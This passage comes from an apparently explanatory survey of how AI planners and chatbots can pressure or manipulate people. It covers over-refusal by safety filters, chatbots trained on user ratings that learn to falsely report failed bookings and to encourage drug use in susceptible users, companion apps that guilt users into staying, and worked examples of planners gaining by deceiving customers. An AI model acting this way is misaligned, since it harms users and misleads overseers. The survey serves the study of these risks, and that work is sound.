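A chatbot freezes by over-refusing, which means turning down requests it could safely have answered. Wide prediction sets make this more likely, because some user could cause harm with almost any useful answer. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix probably wants to avoid mixing them. A worst-case planner that also allows for users who want to mix them may refuse to answer, which leaves the careful user at risk.

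A monitor that checks many simulated replies can also raise false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently of one another, and a filter blocks a message if the monitor flags any reply to it. With 20 simulated replies, the filter blocks 18% of harmless messages. With 100, it blocks 63%. A designer who samples more replies to catch the rare ones therefore also needs a more accurate monitor.

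The driving results show that a monitor with a low refusal rate can still miss most unsafe actions. Llama-3.1-70B rejected only 3% of recoverable actions, but it also caught only 5% of unsafe ones. GPT-5 caught 92% of unsafe actions but also rejected nearly all other actions. Both are older models that weren't trained for the task, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current chatbots refuse harmless questions.

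Bajcsy and Fisac's filter can reduce refusals by replacing a risky message with a safer one, so the child still gets help with her food. This works only if the fallback can find a useful alternative, and a fallback whose only objective is to avoid failure won't favor a helpful message over a refusal.

### Are sets harder to exploit?

Bajcsy and Fisac's claim about manipulation depends on a prediction set treating likely and unlikely responses alike. A planner that ignores likelihoods can't favor a trick just because it will probably work.

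Suppose a store's shopping assistant can make a plain offer or falsely claim that only one item is left. These are illustrative payoffs for the store:

| Message | Customer buys | Customer asks a question | Customer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| False claim | 10 | 1 | −5 |

An exit has a lower payoff after the false claim because the customer may feel cheated and never return. Suppose the plain offer leads to a purchase 30% of the time, a question 40% and an exit 30%, while the false claim leads to 60%, 10% and 30%. An averaging planner makes the false claim because its average payoff is 4.6, compared with 3.4 for the plain offer. A worst-case planner makes the plain offer because its worst payoff is 0, compared with −5 for the false claim.

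So far the claim holds up. But the prediction set depends on the system's internal state, which changes with every message:

$$z' = f(z, a, h, o), \qquad \text{next prediction set} = C(z')$$

Here *a* is the chatbot's message, *h* is the person's response and *o* is anything else the system observes. By choosing *a*, the chatbot partly determines which set comes next.

Suppose the assistant first falsely tells the customer that every other store charges more. If the system then stops predicting that she will leave, the worst payoff of a plain offer rises from 0 to 1. The worst-case planner gains by misleading her, just as the car at the junction gained by blocking the lane. The false claim about the last item now also has a worst payoff of 1, so the planner no longer has any reason to avoid it.

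Bajcsy and Fisac made their claim about predictions used for safety. A safety filter is not designed to make sales, but deception can still serve its purpose. Telling the child that any bowl might explode could remove "takes a metal bowl" from the set of predicted responses as effectively as telling her the truth.

The filter also leaves the main chatbot free to manipulate the user. The theorem holds for any messages the chatbot proposes, including those aimed at the user's most likely weakness, as long as the conversation stays out of the failure set. A designer could count deception as a failure, but the system would then have to recognize it. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that people could misuse better models of human-AI feedback to build manipulative systems.

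#### Does steering make people predictable?

Steering people toward predictable replies helps a planner only if it can predict how they will reply after being steered. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant evidence. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about investing or loneliness. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and some knew personal details about the participant. Each person rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

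Four language models then read the conversations and predicted the change in belief. When the models had no personal information, their predictions across all conversations correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o's best result, 0.54, came from personalized conversations with a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that more obvious persuasion is easier to predict.

This evidence only weakly supports the worry about steering. All four models did worst when the aim was beneficial and the conversation was personalized, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. For three of them, the average size of the error didn't differ significantly between chatbot versions.

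Predictions improve when they are based on a person's own habits. For *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues (2026) recorded over 1,000 hours of everyday speech from 14 people wearing smartwatches. Their program looked for personal habits, such as deflecting when challenged by an authority figure, and used them to predict what the person would do next in a conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions scored 0.60 when based on the person's own habits and 0.46 when based on someone else's.

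The researchers want to help people catch themselves before they do something they will regret, and participants wanted to change 114 of the detected habits. A manipulative system could exploit the same habits. The program predicts a single likely behavior, so a planner could use it to target a person's most likely weakness. To build a prediction set, a designer would need the program to list the other plausible behaviors too.

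### Chatbots that learn from ratings

A chatbot can learn to exploit people's reactions without a prediction set. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). After each round of conversations, they adjusted the model toward the replies with good ratings and away from the others.

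Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since the simulated users couldn't see the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded it for agreeing with them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognize them from what they revealed about themselves and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. These are the chances of a thumbs-up:

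| User | Honest reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (98%) | 80% | 10% |
| Susceptible (2%) | 30% | 90% |

Honest replies to everyone earn a thumbs-up 79.0% of the time. Giving harmful replies only to the susceptible users raises this to 80.2%. The gain is small, but the other users' ratings don't fall, so training doesn't discourage the harmful replies.

A worst-case planner that didn't know whether a user was susceptible would choose the honest reply, because its worst result is 30%, compared with 10% for the harmful reply. Once the conversation revealed that the user was susceptible, the planner would choose the harmful reply, which has a 90% result for such users, so the set of predicted responses protects them only until the system can identify them.

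Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to help, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of making the booking.

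No real people took part, and a language model produced the ratings. The researchers argue that the results matter if a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. The study shows that this kind of training can find such users, but it didn't measure how many there are.

### What companion apps say to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app and classified the replies to the goodbye.

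In five of the six companion apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellness and used no such tactics, so a companion app can do without them.

In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye chosen from a list. The researchers randomly varied the companion's reply. Participants could then leave or keep chatting. The effect size is the difference from a plain goodbye, in standard deviations.

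| Companion's reply | Further messages from the user | Extra time | Effect size for messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | – |
| Says it has one more thing to tell her | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 1.31 |
| Pretends to grab her arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 0.61 |
| Complains that she hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 0.67 |
| Acts surprised that she is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 0.53 |
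| Says it exists only for her | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 0.43 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that enjoyment contributed. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of these, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, so some of the extra engagement was repeated goodbyes. Many participants wrote back just to be polite.

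The participants were paid, had just met their companion, and said goodbye when instructed. People who have talked to a companion for months might react more strongly, or might know its habits and ignore them. The audit also can't show how the apps choose their replies. The makers may have trained the apps to keep users online or written needy characters on purpose, and nothing in the audit suggests that the apps plan over prediction sets.

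### Experiments with hidden goals

The largest 2026 experiment tested whether manipulative language makes a chatbot more effective. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one choice.

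In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies in the first version and still appeared in 8.8% in the second.

Even so, the two versions were about equally effective on policy questions. Both changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to sign a petition. On investments, both versions again outperformed the cards, and the manipulative instructions helped only in strengthening views that people already leaned toward. On supplements, only the version with manipulative instructions changed more minds than the cards did.

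Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief, but this may be because the model used them more on people who were already resisting. The experiment also can't distinguish manipulation from ordinary argument, since a participant may have changed her mind because the model gave her a good reason.

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between manipulative wording and its effects. They applied nine existing measures of manipulation or persuasion to their conversations, and eight had no significant relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change. A safety filter that looks for manipulative phrases could therefore miss the messages that influence people most.

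In both experiments, the chatbot followed a prompt that gave it a goal. So did the model in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which was randomly assigned to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant had named and was unsure about. None of these chatbots had an explicit prediction set, so the experiments show how language models can change people's beliefs but don't test whether planning with sets would prevent such changes.

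People can better resist a chatbot's manipulation if they see the tactics it is using. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points them out during the conversation. On a 100-point scale, participants moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a difference of half a standard deviation. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in both groups, so a warning that works on average may still leave some people as vulnerable as before.

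## When influence becomes pressure or manipulation

A customer may buy a kettle because a chatbot gave her a good reason or because it invented a deadline. The chatbot has influenced her in both cases, but she has grounds to complain only about the invented deadline.

Pressure changes the options a person has, while manipulation interferes with how she judges them. Coercion is the extreme form of pressure, which leaves her only one acceptable option. Philosophers disagree about where each begins, and the cases they find hard closely resemble ones that arise at road junctions and in online stores.

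### Coercion and the baseline

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his account, one person coerces another out of doing something when he credibly threatens to make doing it worse for her than not doing it, and she holds back at least partly because of the threat.

A threat makes someone worse off than some baseline, and an offer doesn't. The baseline is obvious when a robber demands a wallet, since people can normally keep their wallets without getting hurt. Nozick's harder case is a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs a task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. In *Coercion*, Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral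 baseline.

When the two baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the standard starting point, used the moral baseline and proposed a two-part test. The proposal must threaten to leave the person worse off than she ought to be, and she must have no reasonable choice except to give in.

A car that blocks the main road to finish its turn meets both parts. The driver on the main road has priority, so the car leaves her worse off than she ought to be, and her only reasonable choice is to stop. If robotaxis did this all over a city for a year, she would come to expect it, and by the statistical baseline the next car that blocked her would make her no worse off than usual. A large fleet can shift that baseline through its own behavior, so a company that measured pressure against current traffic might find less of it every year.

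The moral baseline avoids this problem but depends on rules that may not exist, for example where two lanes merge and neither has priority. It also makes justified coercion hard to describe. Kiener's example is a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot". Many philosophers want to call that coercion and then say it is legitimate. A designer could take the same two steps with an automated ambulance that forces cars aside, first measuring how much it limits other drivers and then asking whether the emergency justifies it.

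These theories also fit planners awkwardly because, according to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that a person or a group does the coercing. A fallen tree closes a lane as effectively as a car does, but nobody would call that coercion. The car differs because a planner put it there to make the driver stop, which raises the question of intent.

### Hidden influence, bypassed reason and trickery

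Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) tests this definition and several others against examples. The hidden-influence definition accounts well for misdirection and for subtler cases, such as a surgeon who says "90% survival" instead of "10% fatality" to steer a patient toward an operation.

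Obvious influence is a hard case for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. A companion app that pretends to grab a user's arm when she says goodbye also makes its aim obvious. A defender of the definition can reply that someone who notices a guilt trip either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and simply acts for a bad reason. But a user who stays for another minute out of guilt could still leave, and saying that she acted for a bad reason doesn't explain what was wrong with the app's message.

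Other definitions describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis, but extending it to any influence that isn't a rational argument covers far too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs add no information for a smoker who already knows the risks, yet few people call them manipulative. Under the broader definition, the safety system that used capital letters to warn a simulated driver about a real obstacle would also be manipulative.

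Trickery accounts deal with that case better. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. For example, alarm is appropriate when it is about a real obstacle, but not when it is about a deadline that doesn't exist.

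Nagging is a problem for this account too, because it needn't involve any false belief or misplaced emotion. Some philosophers conclude that pressure short of coercion is a second kind of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite the two kinds by arguing that both induce a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's better judgment. Shlomo Cohen argued the same year that manipulation cannot be strictly defined.

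Distinguishing pressure from manipulation is useful to designers because the two need different remedies. A customer manipulated by a false deadline needs to be told the truth. That wouldn't help a driver under pressure from a car blocking the lane, because the driver already knows the truth and needs the car to move.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation undermines its target's autonomy. Susser and colleagues hold that it does. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so claims that a technology reduces autonomy need evidence.

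### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Definitions written for people assume a manipulator with a mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, instead describe manipulation by AI along four dimensions:

- A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training.
- It has intent if it acts on that incentive through something that works like reasoning or planning.
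- Its influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- The influence is harmful if people would have been better off without it.

Engineers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path leads from the system's action, through a person's behavior, to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to control that behavior. For the car at the junction, the path runs from blocking the lane to the driver stopping to a faster turn.

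An incentive to change people's beliefs does little, by itself, to show that a system is manipulative. Software that chooses the order of a student's math exercises earns its reward by changing what she believes about math, and it would be useless if it didn't. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since an untrained model could produce a manipulative sentence by chance.

To tell whether a recommendation system has harmed its users, researchers must again choose a baseline, in this case what users would have seen without the system. Carroll and colleagues point out that this could be a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and each may give a different answer. If users would have become more politically extreme without the system, it isn't clear that their "natural" development is the right standard.

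Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The companion app is also hard to classify this way. Many users noticed the plea and didn't welcome it, but they could still close the app, so "coerced" seems too strong.

### What a planner can intend

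A planner intends to influence a person, in a sense that engineers can test, if it chose its action because of the predicted effect on her and would have chosen differently without that effect. This definition does not require the planner to be conscious.

For a worst-case planner, engineers can run the test by repeating its calculation with a different set. The real choice uses *C*(*a*), the responses that remain possible after action *a*. The comparison uses *C*<sub>0</sub>, the set that the planner would use if its action had no effect on the person:

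$$a^{0} = \arg\max_{a} \min_{h \in C_0} u(a,h)$$

If *a*<sup>0</sup> differs from the real choice, the effect on the person changed what the planner chose. At the junction, let *C*<sub>0</sub> be {yield, continue}. With its real predictions, the car blocks the lane for a payoff of 6. If blocking had no effect on the driver, she might continue and hit the car, so the worst payoff of blocking would be −100 and the car would creep forward instead for a payoff of 1. The car therefore blocks the lane to stop her. A car that brakes for a speed bump may also slow the driver behind, but it would brake anyway, so slowing her is a side effect.

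This is close to the definitions that Carroll and colleagues review. Under Henry Ashton's definition, which borrows from criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. An explicit planner suits such tests because engineers can inspect its predictions and payoffs and rerun it with different ones.

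A language model usually has no separate prediction to remove, so researchers have to study its behavior. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. To apply this idea, a developer could train one copy of a shopping assistant on simulated customers who react to deadlines and another on customers who ignore them. If only the first copy invents deadlines, it probably does so because of their effect on customers. The chatbot that learned to give harmful replies only to susceptible users provides similar evidence, since its behavior changed with how the user was likely to react.

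The test can miss an influence that has a second cause. If an assistant can show only three kettles and would have left out the cheapest one anyway, the test finds no intent, even if leaving it out also raises profits.

A finding of intent also doesn't show that anything is wrong. Turn signals exist to change what other drivers do, and a car that used them only when they had an effect would meet the test for intent every time. A system can also do wrong without intending to mislead. The philosopher Michael Klenk describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any reasons to act. That fits a planner that scores messages only by sales, because it uses whichever claims sell more, whether they are true or false.

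*Manipulation and the AI Act (2025)* lists other places to look for intent, including the designers' aims, the product's purpose and its foreseeable effects. Looking at foreseeable effects avoids the need to examine a system's internal workings. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for unsafe systems whether or not those systems have intent of their own.

### Measuring lost options

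Deciding whether a planner has put pressure on someone means comparing her options before and after. The simplest method is to count them. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that anyone who ranks option sets by the freedom they offer has to use counting if the ranking meets three conditions:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. A choice between two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
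3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Under the first condition, a driver who can only stop is as free as one who can only drive on. The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ranks a choice among three awful ones as highly as a choice among three excellent ones.

A second method weights the options by their value to the person. In its simplest version, a set's value is the value of its best option. Removing an option she would never have chosen then doesn't lower the set's value, which is sometimes right. But someone has to estimate her values, and if a store's planner uses a wrong estimate that she prefers the store's own brand, it will calculate that hiding the other brands does her no harm.

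The third measure is empowerment, which the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here *A* is her action, *S*′ is the situation that follows, and *I* is the information, in bits, that *A* and *S*′ give about each other. The maximum is over all the probabilities she could assign to her actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about, so two outcomes give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

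The three measures can give completely conflicting results. Suppose a customer wants a kettle, and an assistant can show her one of three pages, each of which also lets her buy nothing. An outcome is the model of kettle she ends up with, if any, and the values of the outcomes to her are illustrative.

| Page | Number of options | Value of the best option | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kettle from four sellers, worth 5 to her | 5 | 5 | 1 bit |
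| Two different kettles, worth 4 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.58 bits |
| One kettle that suits her perfectly, worth 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 bit |

The first page ranks highest by number of options, although its four listings lead to the same kettle. The third page ranks highest by value, and the second by empowerment. A designer who promises to preserve the customer's options therefore has to say which measure they mean.

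Empowerment has the advantage of detecting options that exist only in name. Suppose a subscriber can keep a service or press "cancel". She has two options whether or not the button is reliable, but her empowerment falls from 1 bit if it always works to 0.32 bits if it works only half the time.

However, empowerment ignores whether an outcome is good or bad. Before the car blocks the junction, the driver can yield, continue or accelerate, with three different outcomes. Afterwards she can stop, hit the car or hit it harder, again with three different outcomes. Her one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits both times, although her acceptable options have gone from three to one. A longer horizon helps show the difference, because a wrecked car can't go anywhere. The choice of horizon matters just as much when a planner uses empowerment as part of its own goal.

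### Four cases

The tests give different results in four ordinary situations, two on the road and two in a store.

| Case | Chosen for its effect on her? | Acceptable options removed | Hidden or misleading? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car inches forward to signal | Yes | None | No | Acceptable influence |
| A car closes a gap | Yes | Merging now | No | Pressure |
| An assistant omits the cheaper product | Depends on the reason | None formally | Yes | Manipulation if chosen for its effect |
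| An assistant invents urgency | Yes | None | Yes | Manipulation |

#### A car inches forward

The car, stopped behind the line, moves 30 centimeters to show the approaching driver that it plans to turn, and stays clear of the main road. This meets the test for intent, but the driver can see the movement, it gives her true information, and she still has all the options she had before.

The signal turns into pressure if the car's nose enters her lane, because continuing then becomes riskier for her. If the planner has already decided to wait and moves the car only to make her brake, the signal is a bluff. That would be manipulation, even though the movement is in plain view.

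#### A car closes a gap

Suppose a driver on an entry ramp signals that she wants to merge, and an automated car on the highway speeds up to close the gap and keep her behind it. She can no longer merge, and if her lane is ending she may have to stop. The car has pressured her without hidden influence or trickery, since she understands exactly what is happening and believes nothing false.

Whether the car's behavior is also coercion depends on the baseline. Drivers often leave room for merging traffic, so the merging driver is worse off than she could have expected. But traffic already on the highway usually has priority. When it does, she has no right to the gap, so under Wertheimer's test the car isn't coercing her, though it may still be putting pressure on her.

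#### An assistant omits the cheaper product

A customer asks for a kettle under $50. The store has two that suit her, at $25 and $45, and the assistant mentions only the $45 one. The $25 kettle is still on the website, so every option remains formally available, and a count of the products on sale would show no loss. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts the way she decides, which describes this case well.

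The store can rightly reply that an assistant has to leave out most of its kettles, but that doesn't justify every omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives a similar example of a man in a packed subway car who can't avoid bumping into people, and who uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door. So it matters why the assistant left out the $25 kettle. The omission is an error if its catalog was out of date, but if it did so because it had learned that customers who see both kettles buy the cheaper one, it is steering the customer, and this works only because she doesn't know about the omission.

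The assistant's influence becomes more like pressure as she comes to rely on it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine has coercive power over users who depend on it, because it can hide results to serve its own aims. David Zimmerman made a similar argument about job offers. He described an employer who offers starvation wages to a man stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman compares the offer with what the man's situation would be if he could leave. The same comparison should apply to an assistant that hides the $25 kettle and then offers $5 off the other one.

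#### An assistant invents urgency

The assistant tells the customer that the price will go up in ten minutes, when it will be the same tomorrow. She can still leave, compare prices and come back, but she believes she has fewer options because buying tomorrow at today's price no longer seems possible. The influence is partly visible, since she can see that the store wants her to hurry, but the reason she is given for hurrying is false.

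If the store really did raise the price after ten minutes, the same sentence would be true. It would then be pressure, because the store would have made waiting more expensive. Whether that wrongs her depends on the baseline, since she may have no claim to the lower price. A filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish a true deadline from a false one.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on it two days later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions in the guidelines, all of which must hold:

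1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behavior causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

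There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidelines don't require human intent to deceive, despite the word "purposefully", and that it is enough for the system to use the techniques. Companies have some protection if their systems manipulate people only incidentally and they took suitable precautions. A chatbot that makes up facts is also outside the ban if its provider has warned users that this can happen.

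The ban is broader than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence because it also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. It still allows what the guidelines call lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as it is transparent and accurate. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that, under the guidelines, advertising tailored to a user's preferences is "not inherently manipulative".

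The invented deadline is clearly a deceptive technique, and it may well distort the customer's decision. But paying $20 too much for a kettle is hardly significant harm, so the ban probably doesn't apply. That may hold even if the assistant deceives many customers. The guidelines consider cumulative effects and the number of people affected, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effects on each individual must also be material and significant. The ban might therefore cover an assistant that used the same trick to sell ruinous loans but miss one that cheated a million customers out of a few dollars each.

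Consumer law fills part of this gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, with no proof of significant harm required. One is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush a consumer's decision.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. Loneliness isn't on that list, so a companion app that exploits lonely users would have to fall under the general ban on manipulation instead.

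The EU amended the Act in 2026 without changing the ban on manipulation. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 added two prohibitions to Article 5, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, confirms that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the new prohibitions at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the ban on manipulation.

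None of this does much to protect the driver on the ramp, because closing a gap in plain view is neither subliminal nor deceptive and doesn't impair her ability to make an informed decision. Rules against pressure on the road have to come from traffic law.

### Rules of the road

Some of the oldest traffic rules limit the pressure drivers can put on each other, though they don't usually use that word. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, a driver who must give way may not continue if this could force others to change speed or direction abruptly. That rules out blocking the lane at the junction. The convention also bans accelerating while being overtaken, which is one form of closing a gap. EU approval rules require fully automated vehicles to obey the traffic law of the country they drive in, so these rules apply to them too.

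Some technical rules set a numerical limit on acceptable pressure. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, generally prohibits a car from changing lanes if an approaching driver would have to brake harder than 3 m/s². Braking at that rate slows a driver from 30 m/s to 20 m/s in about 3.3 seconds. The driver will notice and may be annoyed, but won't need to make an emergency stop.

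Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a broader approach, calling for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Because that standard is about safety, it may miss successful pressure, which usually ends without a crash.

These rules apply to each maneuver separately, so a car whose lane changes made a hundred drivers a day brake at 2.9 m/s² would stay within the braking limit.

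## Planners that limit their own influence

Traffic law and the EU AI Act allow planners to put considerable pressure on people, so some researchers have built limits into the planner itself. They have tried four main designs. The first lets the planner use its influence only while it has a safe fallback, and the second makes it wait to commit until the person has shown what she will do. The third penalizes the planner for the burdens it imposes on her, and the fourth rewards it for keeping her options open.

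### Influence with a safe fallback

Pandya and colleagues tested their safe-backup method, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), in a simulation with two mugs and two bottles on a table. A robot arm and a person each reach for an object, and neither knows the other's target. If the robot heads for a bottle, the person may switch to a mug and clear the robot's path, but if she doesn't, the arms may collide.

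The method treats this as a reach-avoid game. The robot tries to reach an object without a collision, and an imagined adversary moves the human arm to stop it. The value of a situation *x* is

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{ g(x),\; \min\big\{ l(x),\; \min_{u_R} \max_{u_H \in U} V(x^{+}) \big\} \Big\}$$

Here *g*(*x*) is positive if the arms have collided, and *l*(*x*) is zero or negative if the robot has reached an object. *u*<sub>*R*</sub> is the robot's movement, *u*<sub>*H*</sub> is the human's, and *x*<sup>+</sup> is the situation that follows. If *V* is zero or less, the robot can reach an object without a collision, whatever the adversary does within the set *U*.

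If *U* contained every movement a human arm can make, the robot would hang back. SLIDE uses predictions to make it smaller:

1. A prediction model receives the last second of both arms' movement and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It returns several ways the person might behave, each with a probability.
2. The method drops behaviors whose probability is below a cutoff.
3. For each remaining behavior, it keeps the sufficiently likely paths and notes the smallest and largest movements in them.
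4. The adversary may choose any movement within those limits.

The situation *x* also includes the robot's current probabilities for each behavior, so the robot can start toward the bottle and rely on learning more, as long as it could still turn away if the person kept coming.

The main test had 1,000 trials per method. The simulated human preferred a different type of object from the robot's and switched if both seemed to want the same type.

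| Robot's method | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Simple hand-tuned safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Game with every possible human movement | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Game with predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 24% faster than the version that ignored the robot's influence. It had 19 collisions compared with 15 for that version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

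In the next test, the simulated human never changed her goal. SLIDE still collided in only 1.8% of trials, because the robot tried to influence her, detected that she wasn't switching, and chose another object. Collisions rose to 3.8% against a human who always went for the robot's apparent target. That behavior was the opposite of what the prediction model had learned, so it often fell outside the limits.

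Pandya and colleagues also illustrate a robot that relies on influence without a fallback. It keeps reaching and collides with the person when she doesn't change her goal. They give no collision rate for this controller, so the size of SLIDE's advantage over it is unknown.

SLIDE is designed to prevent collisions with the person, but it doesn't stop the robot from taking away one of her choices. In one simulated encounter, she is reaching for the blue bottle when the robot goes for it, and she settles for a yellow mug. This counts as a complete success in the game because *l*(*x*) measures only whether the robot got an object. At the junction, the method would let a car block the lane as long as it could back out in time. A designer could add "she has no acceptable option left" to the failures that the robot must avoid, but would then have to define that condition for every situation.

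The fallback also depends on how well the adversary's limits are chosen, and SLIDE's cutoffs have no measured coverage. Hu (2026) worked on this problem for a related family of safety filters in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*. In his example, a person crossing the road in front of a car may be walking, at up to 2 meters per second, or riding a Segway, at up to 8. The car must allow for both until the probability of one falls below 20%. A simulated adversary learned to move in ways that kept the car's predictions uncertain.

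Designers can certify such a filter by simulating many encounters and counting the failures. If 459 random encounters all end safely, the designer can be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. But when the car misjudges people in only a few kinds of situation, this method makes the filter more cautious everywhere. Hu instead certifies and uses the filter where the car's inferences are likely to be reliable, which leaves the car more freedom for the same level of safety. The guarantee applies to simulated encounters, and real people may behave differently.

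### Waiting for the answer

A contingency planner has a plan ready for each response, so it can wait to see what the person does before it commits. Suppose the car at the junction edges up to the line, where the other driver can see it, and then decides. If she slows down, it goes and gets a payoff of 9, slightly less than 10 because of the delay. If she continues or accelerates, it waits and gets 0.

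If there is a 70% chance that she yields, this plan is worth 6.3 on average, compared with 2.68 for creeping and 6 for blocking the lane. A planner that chooses by average value therefore has a reason to ask instead of push, as long as she yields more than two thirds of the time.

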